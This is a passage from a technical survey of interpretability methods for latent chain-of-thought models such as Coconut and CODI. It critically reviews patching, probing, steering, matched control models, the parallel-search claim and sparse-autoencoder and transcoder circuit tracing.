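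- an average over other prompts with the same intermediate values
- an average over prompts with different intermediate values
- a random vector

Replacing the third or fifth thought with an average from prompts with different values clearly lowered accuracy, but using an average from prompts with the same values didn't change it. Neither kind of average made a difference at the other positions. Random vectors in the last two positions didn't lower accuracy either, so the model seems to have no longer needed its latent thoughts once it had the second intermediate value.

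This is good evidence that the third and fifth thoughts carry something the answer depends on, and that it transfers between differently worded problems, but weaker evidence that they carry the intermediate value itself. Averaging over prompts that reach 8 in many ways, such as 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 7 + 1, would blur the starting numbers and leave the 8. But with only ten combinations, prompts that shared intermediate values probably often shared their starting numbers too, so a thought that stored 3 and 5 could pass the same test. The evidence that favours 8 over the starting numbers comes from the logit lens.

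In a more demanding experiment, Cywinski and colleagues replaced the fifth thought with an average for another value and checked whether the model gave the answer that this value implies. If the 16 in the team problem becomes 20, the model should calculate 8 + 20 and answer 28. The model almost never gave the implied answer without patching, but did so much more often with it, whether the average came from the same template or from other templates. Random vectors did not have this effect, so the patch does more than damage the calculation. The model still didn't switch very often, and they point out that the unchanged question still implied the original answer.

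If the latent thoughts are changed, the model can still draw on the question. Cywinski and colleagues found signs of both the intermediate values and the final answer in the question's activations, before any latent thought. To remove this information, they averaged the activations over 50 versions of each template with different numbers. The averaged prompt kept the problem's structure but not its numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly.

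Putting the problem's own latent thoughts back in restored accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal use. Averages of latent thoughts from other prompts with the same intermediate values also restored it to about 20%, while averages from prompts with different values did not restore any accuracy. The intermediate values, or something correlated with them, therefore seem to account for nearly all the useful information in the thoughts.

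The gap between 20% and 55% has at least two possible explanations. The model may normally get much of its accuracy from the question rather than from the thoughts. Or the test may be too strict, because some problems need a number from the question in the last step, and the averaging removed that number. The team problem doesn't need one, since its last step is 8 + 16. But if a problem ended with "and then 3 people leave", correct intermediate values would not be enough, because the model would also need the 3.

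### Short and long chains

Liang and Pan found this kind of division between intermediate values and the last input in a much smaller model. Their CODI model has three layers and six latent thoughts. Each step of their polynomial chains multiplies the running value by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 4, 9 and 12, the intermediate value is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The next step gives 37 × 12 + 1 = 445, and the answer is the remainder, 45. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem because it takes two updates.

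On two-hop problems, the intermediate value was readable in all six latent thoughts. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and probes identified it almost perfectly. The last input (12 in the example) was not readable in the thoughts. It appeared at the position where the model answers, and several attention heads there attended directly to the last input in the question.

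Patching confirmed that the two numbers reach the answer by separate routes. When Liang and Pan corrupted the second input, patching in a clean activation at the marker that opens the latent thoughts fully restored accuracy. Patches at the first thought recovered around 80% and at the second around 70%, while patches at later thoughts recovered nothing. When they corrupted the last input instead, no patch to a latent thought helped, but a patch at the answer position fully restored accuracy. The model computes the 37 in its latent thoughts, takes the 12 from the question, and combines them just before it answers.

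They also swapped activations between pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate values. Swapping at the first thought made the model give the other problem's answer in 80.1% of cases, compared with 71.5% at the second thought and 0.5% at the fifth.

Liang and Pan also blocked the answer position from reading the latent thoughts and the markers around them. With all of these blocked, accuracy fell to 3.8% on problems that the model normally got right. They then reopened one position at a time. Accuracy rose to 87% with only the first thought readable, 97% with only the second, 94% with the third, 80% with the fourth, 47% with the fifth and 28% with the sixth. The fifth thought can therefore help the model answer, although the earlier result alone makes it look useless.

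The fifth thought is enough for nearly half of the problems when the model can read nothing else at the answer position, yet swapping it changes almost nothing. This is probably because the model normally reads the earlier thoughts there too, and they still carry the original value after a late swap. An early swap can spread to the later thoughts, because the model computes them afterwards. It is therefore hard to conclude from patching alone that the model does its important work early.

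With three hops there are two intermediate values, and the model usually formed both. The first became readable early in the latent thoughts, and the second was clearest near the marker that closes them. The last input again went straight to the answer position. The full sequence appeared in most training runs, but in some only the later value was readable.

The latent thoughts reliably showed only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, on chains of four or more hops, including chains of 31. Liang and Pan varied the number of latent thoughts from 1 to 20 and tried more layers and attention heads, but none of these changes reliably produced a longer sequence of intermediate values.

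Their explanation is that the model can often do without the early values, because the task itself erases information. Multiplying by 10, for example, can leave only the remainders 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so 50 possible running values shrink to five. Any input that shares a factor with 50 merges values in this way, and 29 of the 49 possible inputs do. The probability that none of the last three inputs does so is

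$$\left(\frac{20}{49}\right)^3 \approx 7\%$$

This means that a model can often predict the answer from a rough summary of the early steps plus the last few inputs.

With a prime number in place of 50, no input merges values, so the whole history still matters. When Liang and Pan used 41, even the last intermediate value vanished from the latent thoughts in long chains. Across all chain lengths, CODI's accuracy was 8.7% with 41 and 44% with 50, while a model with written steps scored 100% on both. Liang and Pan saw the same pattern in a second task that used lookup tables instead of multiplication, so the effect isn't specific to this kind of arithmetic.

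The result complicates checking hidden steps against a gold trace. If a tool doesn't find an expected value on a long chain, the tool may have missed it, or the model may never have computed it. These cases look the same from outside, and a model that skips steps can still be right often enough to seem competent.

Liang and Pan also tested which part of CODI's training produces the readable values. The late values remained when they removed the term that aligns the student's activation with the teacher's, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's written solutions. This supports the suspicion that CODI's thoughts are readable largely because the same network also learned to write the steps out.

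### Removing one thought at a time

Both of these studies used problems with a fixed structure. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (ICML 2026) uses standard test sets instead. It intervenes on Coconut and CODI, each with three base models of different sizes. The main experiment sets one of the six latent thoughts to zero, recomputes everything after it, and counts how often the final answer changes.

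Replacing a thought with zeros changed the answer on GSM8k in about 10 to 20% of cases for several models, and more often for some. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and larger models' answers changed less often than smaller models'. The effect also depended on which thought was replaced, and in several models it peaked in the middle of the sequence. In the CODI model built on Llama, six ways of ablating a thought produced similar patterns across the steps, so the pattern there doesn't depend on using zeros.

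These rates are far below those in Liang and Pan's small model, where one early swap changed nearly every answer. Much of the difference could be because a pretrained model has other ways to reach the answer, since it can often get part of the way there from the question alone. A rate of 10% therefore doesn't show that the model left the thought unused on the other 90% of problems.

The rate also counts wrong answers that became right together with right answers that became wrong. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports the two separately for patched latent-reasoning models. The type of change matters most for weak models, because if a model gets most problems wrong, many of its changed answers may only replace one wrong number with another.

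*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also cuts the reasoning short after one thought, two thoughts and so on, and records when the correct answer first appears. On CommonsenseQA, the correct answer appeared within the first few thoughts for most of the problems the model could solve, while on GSM8k the number of solved problems often kept rising up to the sixth thought. But a problem counts as solved once the model has answered it correctly at any cutoff, even if the model gets it wrong at a later one, so lucky guesses add up and the count can never fall.

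The study then traces how the steps affect each other. It removes one thought, makes the model predict the correct answer from a later thought, and measures how much the prediction changes. In models that write their steps out, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps. In latent reasoning, much more of it skipped over steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early thought to the last one. A wrong value in the fifth thought therefore may not have come from an error in the fourth.

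A final experiment tests whether a latent thought keeps both possible answers available, using yes-or-no questions that the model answered differently across runs. When the researchers scored "yes" and "no" as continuations of a fixed answer sentence, the model seemed to settle on one answer early. But probes trained on the latent thoughts gave both answers substantial probability until the last step. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the alternative remains available inside the model. However, their score is the smaller of the two probabilities, so a probe that can't predict the answer will assign about 0.5 to each and get the highest possible score.

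### Steering that helps and steering that doesn't

If researchers understand what a latent thought does, they should be able to improve it. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, report that they can. They trained Coconut and CODI on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and edited the latent thoughts while the models solved problems. They tried five edits:

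- moving the last two thoughts toward the activations that written reasoning would produce
- turning the second thought toward the final thought from a similar training problem
- moving the second thought in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely
- pulling the hidden states toward the vectors the model uses for ordinary tokens
- moving the states down a learned "energy" score, which falls as the model gets closer to its answer

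Every edit raised accuracy for every model on all four test sets, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain was for Coconut on Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on GSM8k rose from 50.4% to 52.2%, or about 24 more correct answers out of 1,319.

An informal test on a public CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B had a different outcome. The tester averaged each latent thought over many problems, subtracted one average from another, and added the difference to the model's thoughts. Accuracy stayed below the unsteered model's until the later thoughts, where it was about the same as Cywinski and colleagues had found with random vectors. Editing the stored keys and values that attention uses to read the thoughts raised accuracy for some pairs of averages. But the tester tried many pairs and strengths, and most did worse than random vectors, so a few of the successes may be luck.

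The task probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the informal test used arithmetic problems, as did three of the four test sets on which Chang and colleagues saw gains. Model size could matter, since the informal test used a 1-billion-parameter model, smaller than any of theirs. But their gains were nearly as large on the 3-billion-parameter model as on the 8-billion-parameter ones, which gives little reason to expect the gains to disappear in a slightly smaller model.

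The choice of direction is a better explanation. All five of Chang and colleagues' edits depend on the problem the model is working on, whereas the informal test added the same vector to every problem. The difference between an average third thought and an average fifth thought reflects their positions, but averaging has removed the numbers. Such a vector contains no information about whether the next value should be 16 or 14, so there was little reason to expect it to improve the arithmetic.

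If this is right, the two results don't conflict, but the gains still need a better test. Chang and colleagues report no error bars and no comparison with random directions of the same size. Editing toward the correct answer requires knowing which answer is correct, and they don't explain how they get that information for a test problem. They say they chose the settings on separate validation problems, yet the accuracies in their tuning table exactly match the reported test accuracies. This may be a labelling mistake, or they may have tuned the edits on the test problems. Testing both kinds of direction and random ones on the same model would settle most of these questions.

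Some of Chang and colleagues' other results fit badly with the idea that the latent thoughts contain a problem's working. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers, and replacing them with those from another problem changed just 2.5%. They argue that the replacement transfers a reasoning plan, because it shifted the model toward the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. But if a shift can only go toward that answer or away from it, chance alone would produce about 50%.

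Even a solid gain from steering would be weak evidence about what a thought contains. If a vector affects the output at all, shifting it in some direction makes the correct answer more likely, and that direction can be found even if the vector doesn't hold an intermediate step.

### States the model never produces

An intervention can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. No latent thought consists entirely of zeros, and an average over 50 problems may not resemble the thought for any one of them. If the answer changes after such an intervention, the model may have lost information it needed, or the unusual input may have disrupted its computation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* acknowledges this ambiguity in its own use of zeros.

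*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the models that score answers during training, includes a check for this problem. Its documentation cites earlier work in which some of the large effects of patching came from circuits that the model never uses in normal operation. The check records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of an activation $a$ over ordinary runs and then measures how unusual the patched activation is:

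$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

The library measures how far a patched activation is from normal, counting a deviation as larger if ordinary activations rarely vary in that direction. It flags a patch as suspect if this distance is large and the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. A flag doesn't prove that the effect is false. The check can also miss unusual combinations, because an activation can be ordinary by itself but never occur together with the rest of the run. In Liang and Pan's swaps, for example, each activation came from a real problem, but the swap combined one problem's intermediate value with another problem's question.

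Even with realistic states, one effect can have several explanations. When Liang and Pan swapped an early thought and the model gave the other problem's answer, the thought might have contained either the intermediate value (37 in the example above) or the finished answer (45). The patches for a corrupted last input are evidence against the second explanation, because a thought that already contained the answer should have repaired those runs, and none did.

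The thought might instead have contained the inputs 4 and 9, which a later layer then multiplied. The swap can't rule this out, since the model would give the same answer either way. But the lens and the probes found 37 in the thoughts, which is the reason to prefer it.

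## Comparing latent reasoning models with control models

Suppose a lens shows an 8 in the third latent thought of a model that solves the team problem. The 8 may be there because the model feeds its own vectors back in and reasons through them, but it could also be there because the model trained on worked solutions full of such numbers, or because almost any model would show a number at that position. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a matched control, a second model trained the same way except for the mechanism under test. If the lens also shows an 8 in a control without feedback, the 8 is not evidence that the first model reasons through feedback.

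The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{mechanism})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{no mechanism})}$$

A study of a single model can estimate only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often the pattern appears when the mechanism is present. If the pattern appears in 90% of cases with the mechanism and 85% of cases without it, the ratio is about 1.06, and seeing the pattern is almost no evidence for the mechanism. Researchers have used control models most thoroughly to test the claim that Coconut searches several paths at once.

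### The claim of parallel search

Hao and colleagues made this claim about ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words that they designed to require planning. In a miniature version from *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026), every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Each category is a node in a graph, each "every X is a Y" statement is an arrow, and the answer is the candidate reachable from Rex. The real puzzles take three to six steps and contain many dead ends.

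A model that writes its steps has to choose between wug and zug as the next step. If it picks zug, it reaches a dead end and must go back. Breadth-first search avoids this by extending every open path one step at a time. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut does something similar because one latent thought can hold several candidate next steps.

Their evidence comes from making Coconut switch back to text after one or two thoughts and measuring the probability it gives each category as the next word. In a puzzle about someone called Alex, "lempus" was the most likely category after the first thought, with a probability of 0.33. After the second, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through "grimpus" rather than "lempus". Across the test set, the model spread its probability over several candidates after the first thought and over fewer after the second.

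A model running a breadth-first search would spread its probability over several words, but so would a model that doesn't know the next step.

### What one vector could hold

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that latent thoughts could work this way. They constructed weights for a two-layer transformer in which the thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

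Here $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start, and $u_v$ is the vector for node $v$. The node vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the square root keeps the sum at length 1.

Starting from "dax", one step reaches "wug" and "zug", so the first thought combines three nodes. If their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then

$$t_1 = \frac{(1,0,0) + (0,1,0) + (0,0,1)}{\sqrt{3}} \approx (0.58,\ 0.58,\ 0.58)$$

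The dot product of this thought with a node's vector is 0.58 for each of the three nodes and 0 for any node the search hasn't reached. To take the next step, the second layer attends to every arrow that starts at a node in the thought and adds the node at its other end. The feed-forward network then filters out noise and evens out the weights. The step adds "blicket", and all four nodes now score 0.5. The dead end at "zug" doesn't hinder the search, and when the model has to answer, it compares the scores of the two candidates, which are 0.5 for "blicket" and 0 for "gorple".

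In this construction, the number of thoughts only has to match the length of the longest path in the graph. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes its steps as text, the best known method needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes, though Zhu and colleagues leave open whether fewer steps would be enough.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer model from scratch on the ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them, while models of the same size that wrote their steps or answered directly solved about 75%. Its thoughts had larger dot products with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones, and the largest with nodes on the correct path. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyses how training on this graph problem produces such vectors. Hao and colleagues,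 however, started from a pretrained GPT-2, which may have learned to solve the puzzles in another way.

### Answers that need no latent thoughts

Hao and colleagues also trained a variant through the same stages as Coconut, removing the written steps one by one, but without putting continuous thoughts in their place. It scored 95.5% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut and 76.7% for a model trained only on questions and answers. Nearly all of Coconut's advantage over the question-and-answer model on these puzzles therefore came from the staged training. The continuous thoughts mattered more on GSM8k, where the variant scored 21.6% and Coconut scored 34.1%.

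Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short in trained models by inserting the marker that ends it after zero to five of the usual six thoughts. They then recorded the point from which the answer no longer changed. On ProsQA and the similar but easier ProntoQA, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any thoughts to reach their final answer, whereas models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47 to 98% of their steps. On GSM8k, every model needed at least some of its reasoning.

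Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that Coconut might still search while it reads the question, or in its thoughts when it can. But searching can't explain its high score on the puzzles, because it doesn't need to search to get that score.

### One model that answers in three ways

Early stopping has a weakness as a test because it puts a model in a situation it wasn't trained for. A model that always had six thoughts in training may fail without them, even if it could easily have learned to answer without them. The usual alternative is to train a separate model to answer directly, but Cywinski and colleagues object that such a model lacks CODI's exposure to worked solutions.

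They therefore trained one Llama 3.2 1B model to answer directly, write its steps or use latent thoughts, with special markers selecting the mode. All three modes share the same weights and training data.

| Accuracy (%) | Direct | Written steps | Latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 36.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| MultiArith | 67.8 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| SVAMP | 45.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 |

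On GSM8k, the latent thoughts added 4.9 percentage points. In the original CODI paper, CODI on the same base model scored 24.7 points higher than a separately trained direct-answer model. The two gaps are only roughly comparable because the training runs differed, but most of the 24.7 points probably came from the worked solutions. The latent thoughts helped more on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, where they added 15.6 points.

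Dilgren and Wiegreffe extended the comparison to 12 models, covering Coconut and CODI on two base models and three datasets. On the logic puzzles, latent thoughts made no difference for Coconut and a difference of at most 0.4 points for CODI. On GSM8k, latent thoughts added 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2, but for the other three models the effect ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.4.

That loss was for CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, the same combination for which Cywinski and colleagues found a gain. Their training data also included CommonsenseQA, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained only on an enlarged GSM8k. This or another difference in training may have turned the gain into a loss. A difference of a few points from one training recipe is therefore weak evidence for or against latent reasoning in general.

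### Keeping the extra positions and removing the feedback

A direct answer lacks two things that Coconut has, the feedback and the extra positions where the model can compute before it answers. Aswal and colleagues separated them in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, which tests Coconut and CODI on ProsQA and GSM8k. They trained two main controls from the same pretrained GPT-2:

- The pause-token model goes through Coconut's training stages, but a learned token stands in for each latent thought. This token is the same for every problem. The model can still use attention to gather information there, but it can't send a result from its last layer back to its first.
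- The altered-curriculum model keeps Coconut's feedback but changes the order of training. At each training step there is a 30% chance that it practises a different stage from the scheduled one.

They also applied the readouts to an untrained GPT-2 and to one trained only on written steps, with thought positions forced into both. (Untrained here means that the model had its ordinary pretraining but no training on these tasks.)

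The pause-token model reproduced Coconut's search pattern. Coconut's top-ranked candidate was correct in 65% of puzzles after one thought and 93% after four, compared with 65% and 97% for the pause-token model. The spread over candidates narrowed by about the same amount in both. Since the pause-token model has no feedback, this pattern can't be evidence that feedback produces a search.

The altered-curriculum model has the feedback but showed the reverse pattern, falling from 91% to 71%. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the pause-token model again matched Coconut, while the altered-curriculum model was most confident at an intermediate thought.

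The early spread also looks less like a search given the raw probabilities. After one thought, the candidates together received almost no probability in either Coconut or the pause-token model on GPT-2, so the readout was ranking words that neither model was likely to write.

### Arithmetic patterns in the controls

On arithmetic problems, Aswal and colleagues used the logit lens to check how often a thought position showed any correct intermediate result. On GPT-2, the rate was 62% for the pause-token model and 42% for CODI, although CODI solved far more problems. CODI's alternation between readable and less readable thoughts also appeared in Coconut and in the model trained only on written steps.

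The results on Llama are an even bigger problem for anyone relying on a lens. The untrained model showed a correct intermediate result at 31% of positions and CODI at 30%, but the untrained model solved only 8% of the problems while CODI solved 45%. The altered-curriculum model solved 52%, the most of any model with thought positions, but showed a correct result at only 9% of its positions.

These controls show that being able to read a value from a model's activations is weak evidence of how the model computed it or whether the model uses it. They don't show that the values in CODI are accidental, because the pause-token model may also compute intermediate results at its extra positions, using the layers of a single pass. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search for whole gold traces is stricter, but their comparison with traces from other problems doesn't test whether a model without feedback would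 also contain the correct traces.

### Taking the thoughts away

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the latent thoughts or pause tokens when the models answered. These are the accuracies on GPT-2:

| Model | Graphs, with thoughts (%) | Graphs, without (%) | Arithmetic, with thoughts (%) | Arithmetic, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
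| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut does just as well on the graph puzzles without its thoughts, which agrees with the early-stopping results. But on arithmetic, it loses more than three quarters of its correct answers without them.

The altered-curriculum model does better at arithmetic without its latent thoughts. Removing them corrected 184 answers and spoiled 74, so the difference isn't noise. A likely explanation is that the model could still write out its steps. Its mixed training kept returning to early stages, in which the solution is mostly text, so without latent thoughts it may have written the whole solution. Its 39.1% accuracy is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written steps. This would also explain the reversed search pattern, since a model about to write the first step should assign that step a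 high probability. Reading the text it produced would show whether it wrote out the steps.

On Llama the improvement disappeared, and the same model fell slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%. The pause-token model fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, a bigger drop than Coconut's, which was from 33.2% to 12.1%. Pause tokens provide no feedback, so a large drop after removal doesn't show that a model reasons through feedback. The model may have needed only the extra positions, or the input format it was used to.

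Aswal and colleagues patched activations from the original run into a run on a problem with a different answer, to separate the effect of the thoughts' contents from that of the positions they occupy. On the graph puzzles, restoring activations in the question recovered most of the original output, while restoring the thoughts recovered none. On arithmetic with GPT-2, restoring all the thoughts together worked best for Coconut, CODI and the altered-curriculum model, so the contents of their thoughts matter. On Llama, this was true only of CODI. Restoring Coconut's thoughts there did almost nothing, even though removing them lowered its score by 21 points, which suggests that this model depends more on the positions than on their contents.

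### Influence in a few directions

A model that can do without its thoughts may still respond to them. Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in which a small change to a thought has the largest effect on the loss for the correct answer. They computed this sensitivity for many problems and kept just enough directions to account for 95% of it. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, the intervention is

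$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^{\top}h$$

The product $BB^{\top}h$ is the part of the thought that lies along the sensitive directions. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes this part, setting it to 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and larger values amplify the part. The control experiment applied the same scaling to an equal number of random directions.

A GPT-2 vector has 768 dimensions, but Coconut needed only about 12 directions on the graph puzzles and 127 on arithmetic, while CODI needed about 33 and 36. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive part lowered every model's accuracy, while removing random directions had no effect. On the graph puzzles, removing it changed little, but strongly amplifying it changed many more answers from Coconut and the pause-token model than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, since a thought can be unnecessary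 for the answer and still be able to change it.

For Coconut on graphs, the sensitive part makes up only about 2.6% of the thought's length, while 12 random directions would typically capture about 12%. The random edits were therefore larger but still changed fewer answers, which strengthens the comparison. However, the sensitive part was amplified up to 100-fold, which makes it more than twice as long as the original thought. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can change an answer, but not that they do so when the model runs normally.

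The thoughts also change from step to step in different ways on the two tasks. On graphs with GPT-2, copying the current thought was the best way to predict the next one in Coconut, CODI and the pause-token model. On arithmetic, Coconut's and CODI's thoughts kept changing, and a small trained network predicted them better than copying did. Static thoughts can still be used, however. On Llama, Coconut's thoughts stayed almost static on arithmetic too, but removing them hurt performance.

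### Where superposition does appear

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined three kinds of model for superposition, their term for a vector holding several candidates at once. The first was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and no training in latent reasoning. They fed it weighted mixtures of word vectors in place of single words, a method known as Soft Thinking. Replacing a mixture with its most likely word barely changed the later activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, because the mixtures already consisted mostly of one word.

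They next trained Coconut on GPT-2 and three other pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. When they decoded GPT-2's thoughts, the final answer dominated from the first step, whereas in a model that wrote out its steps, the next node dominated at first and the answer only at the end. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it through its latent thoughts.

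Results differed for small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. Their thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node but kept substantial weight on its wrong neighbours. Without the thoughts, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, and a 12-layer model's from 91.2% to 34.1%.

Guessing between the two candidates would give 50% accuracy, so the model must often have named some other node when its accuracy fell to 13.8% without its thoughts. This would make sense, since it was trained to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of a search and confusion about which node to output.

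Width also mattered. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared two models of about 15 million parameters each. A two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while thoughts hardly helped a 12-layer model with vectors of 320 numbers, which scored 72.4% with them and 70.0% without. This loosely fits the theory, because a vector that adds up many nodes needs enough dimensions to keep them distinct.

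### Could the search be real but unnecessary?

A proponent of the parallel search explanation could reply that ProsQA is too easy. GPT-2 has 12 layers and the puzzles have at most six steps, so a single pass has at least two layers for each step. The model might be able to search in its thoughts but not need to for these puzzles, just as people who can do long division don't use it for 10 ÷ 2. Removing the thoughts would then show only that the model can also solve the puzzles without them.

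The from-scratch models make this reply plausible, since some of them do seem to use superposition. The arithmetic results also show that the same training method can produce thoughts a model needs. But the reply is only that a search is possible, while the original argument was that the readouts show one in pretrained Coconut. The pause-token model produces the same readouts without feedback, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the final answer where a search should have shown intermediate nodes. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require search, but if the task is too easy to reveal a search, it can't support the claim that one takes place.

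Longer graphs would be a fairer test of whether Coconut uses its feedback to search. With paths of 30 or 40 steps, a 12-layer model could no longer use a separate layer for each step, so the pause-token model should fall behind if Coconut does search this way. Training a pause-token model from scratch would test whether the superposition in the small models depends on feedback.

### The minimum set of controls

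Anyone who claims that a model reasons through its latent thoughts should report at least the following:

1. The same readout on an untrained model and on one trained only with written steps. On Llama, this would have revealed that CODI's rate of readable intermediate results was no higher than the untrained model's.
2. A pause-token model with the same training data and stages. Only differences from this model can count as evidence for feedback.
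3. A direct-answer mode in the same network, to measure how much accuracy the thoughts add once every mode has learned from the same solutions.
4. Removal of the thoughts together with a swap of their contents between problems, and random edits of the same size for comparison. Removal alone can't distinguish a model that needs the information in its thoughts from one that needs the positions.
5. At least two base models, several training runs and a task on which the pause-token and direct-answer controls do clearly worse. The altered-curriculum model's gain from losing its thoughts appeared on GPT-2 and vanished on Llama, so a result from one base model may not hold for the next.

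## Features, circuits and trajectories across steps and loops

If patching a whole latent thought changes the answer, something in that vector matters, but the patch doesn't show which part matters or what later layers do with it. To find out, researchers split activations into parts and trace how the parts affect each other. They can also measure how far the whole vector moves at each step. Most of these methods come from work on ordinary transformers, and some of their assumptions fail for loops and latent thoughts.

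### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It is a small separate network that researchers train on activations collected from the model they are studying. For an activation $h$, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two halves of this network, in slightly different notation, as

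$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $f$, with one entry for each feature. The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by its direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. A common training loss is

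$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises information lost in reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The network can rebuild it exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. The penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. A dictionary can therefore pick out a direction that no individual number in the vector represents.

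To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and guess what they have in common. These guesses have often turned out too neat. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to God. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how enthusiasm faded in 2024 and 2025, when different teams got different dictionaries of features from the same model. Good results on the usual summary scores aren't enough to confirm the labels, because dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

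In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study reasoning in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They gave the models GSM8K problems with and without worked examples in the prompt, then copied the strengths of selected features from the run with examples into the run without. This raised the log-probability of the correct answer in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. The useful information was spread across many features, not just those that differed most between the runs, so it is hard to attribute the reasoning to any particular feature.

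### Tracing influence between features

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but its decoder predicts a later activation instead of rebuilding the one the encoder read. A transcoder therefore describes a computation, rather than a state as a sparse autoencoder does. The version in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reads the state at one layer, keeps only the $K$ largest feature values, and predicts the state at the next layer. A more common version replaces a single feed-forward network.

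Because the decoder is linear, researchers can calculate how much one feature contributes to another. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and writes along direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ reads along direction $e_j$, the direct contribution is

$$a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If feature $i$ has a strength of 2 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.0 to the input of feature $j$. In an attribution graph for a prompt, the nodes are the active features and the arrows are these contributions. Where attention carries information between positions, the calculation holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the model's run on that prompt. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoders fail to predict.

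Anthropic published graphs of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. The graphs showed steps that the model's explanation left out, but the researchers reported that they gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

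Later work suggests that this method may not need a learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward networks are as sparse as sparse autoencoder features, and built a circuit-tracing method that uses these neurons. Neurons are part of the model, so using them avoids the reconstruction errors of a dictionary.

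### Extending the graph to loops and latent thoughts

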